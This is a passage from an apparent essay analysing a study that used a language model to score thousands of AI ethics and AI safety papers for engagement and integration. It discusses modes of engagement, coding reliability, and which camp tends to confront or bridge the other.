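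The engagement scale measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper gets 1 if it never addresses the other field as a field, 2 for a passing mention, 3 if the discussion is a major thread, and 4 if it is the central topic. Using the other field's methods doesn't count. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together:

1. It stays within one field's way of seeing the problem, or treats the other field only as an opponent.
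2. It includes topics from both fields without connecting them as concerns of each.
3. It argues explicitly that the fields' concerns are connected.
4. It develops a joint definition, method or proposal that serves both.

Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. Neither scale has a midpoint, so the model could not choose one whenever it was unsure. The two scores together place each paper in one of four modes of engagement:

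| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | avoid the other field's arguments | low | low | 1,688 (96.0%) | 1,680 (94.8%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | work side by side on separate agendas | low | high | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | map disagreements and look for joint work | high | high | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
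| Radical confrontation | try to discredit the other field | high | low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

Overall, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged. This is not as bad as it sounds, because someone proving a theorem about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics, just as most papers on heart surgery don't cover public health.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence can lead to co-optation. In this mode, the camps may share a conference but hold separate panels, or agree that one will handle fairness and the other alignment. Both can then neglect problems that span the two fields, and either can cite the other's concerns merely as cover.

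Their scoring does not isolate papers that mention the other field only for cover, though. A paper counts as coexistence only if it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, so a safety paper that added a sentence about fairness for show would get a 2 for integration and be classed as disengaged. About 34 percent of all safety papers refer to ethics research and are still disengaged, compared with 21 percent of ethics papers that refer to safety. If researchers are citing each other for cover, most of those citations are probably in the disengaged papers, among hundreds of ordinary ones.

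Papers in the three rarer modes named discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50 percent, compared with 35 percent). But they worked less often on fairness methods that might reduce that risk (18 to 25 percent, compared with 30 percent). Critics of the both-and framing complain about this practice of mentioning a harm without working on the remedy. However, the pattern also included confrontational ethics papers, and the individual differences were small enough to be due to chance.

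The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in a rarer mode. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human ratings were no longer independent of the model's.

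They checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified just 2 percent of the full group, about 67 papers belonged in other modes, more than the 59 it classified as bridging.

### Who makes offers and who refuses them

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers were more likely to coexist with it or try to bridge the two. This fits the public quarrel, in which safety advocates have made most of the offers to work together and ethics critics have made most of the refusals. Häggström found a similar imbalance in calls for the other camp to be quiet.

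Safety papers try to bridge the two fields more often than ethics papers do, mostly because they are more likely to mention the other field (40 percent, compared with 25 percent of ethics papers). Among papers that do mention it, similar shares look for joint work, at 5.4 percent of safety papers and 4.8 percent of ethics papers. But ethics papers that mention safety research are much more likely to attack it than safety papers that mention ethics research are to attack ethics (5.5 percent compared with 0.9 percent).

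The difference in confrontation is also more robust than the difference in bridging. If the model had misjudged five of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side, the overall difference in bridging would probably no longer be statistically significant. The difference in confrontation would probably remain significant even without eight of the 26 ethics papers.

Part of that gap may come from the sources Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used. The ethics conferences publish essays in philosophy, law and social criticism, fields where attacking another school of thought is normal. The safety collection contains many technical papers and excludes blog posts, although safety researchers do much of their arguing on blogs and forums. If Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had included those, they might have found far more than six attacks on AI ethics.

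Someone who writes a confrontational paper may still be willing to cooperate. They may think, as several critics do, that warnings of doom advertise the companies' products, and still sign a letter with a safety group. The counts also don't show whether an offer to cooperate was worth accepting. A safety researcher can write a bridging paper without giving up any funding or influence. An ethics researcher who believes safety researchers have more of both may see confrontation as the only way to get their attention.

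The papers' disagreement is narrower than the word "confrontation" suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model record the positions that the 163 papers engaging with the rivalry took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions it recorded, 71 percent endorsed the risk or remedy, 26 percent accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4 percent rejected it as overstated, misframed or inadequate. No human independently checked this coding, but it suggests that even these papers seldom dismiss a specific danger outright.

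Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discussed public oversight, including independent audits and incident reporting. On the ethics side, only one of the 21 bridging papers did, compared with seven of the 26 papers that confronted safety research. The numbers are small, and discussing audits is not the same as supporting a particular law. Still, a safety group looking for partners on an audit bill might do better to approach the ethics researchers who attack its field than those who are trying to build bridges to it. The two groups could reach an incompletely theorized agreement, supporting the audits without first agreeing about extinction.
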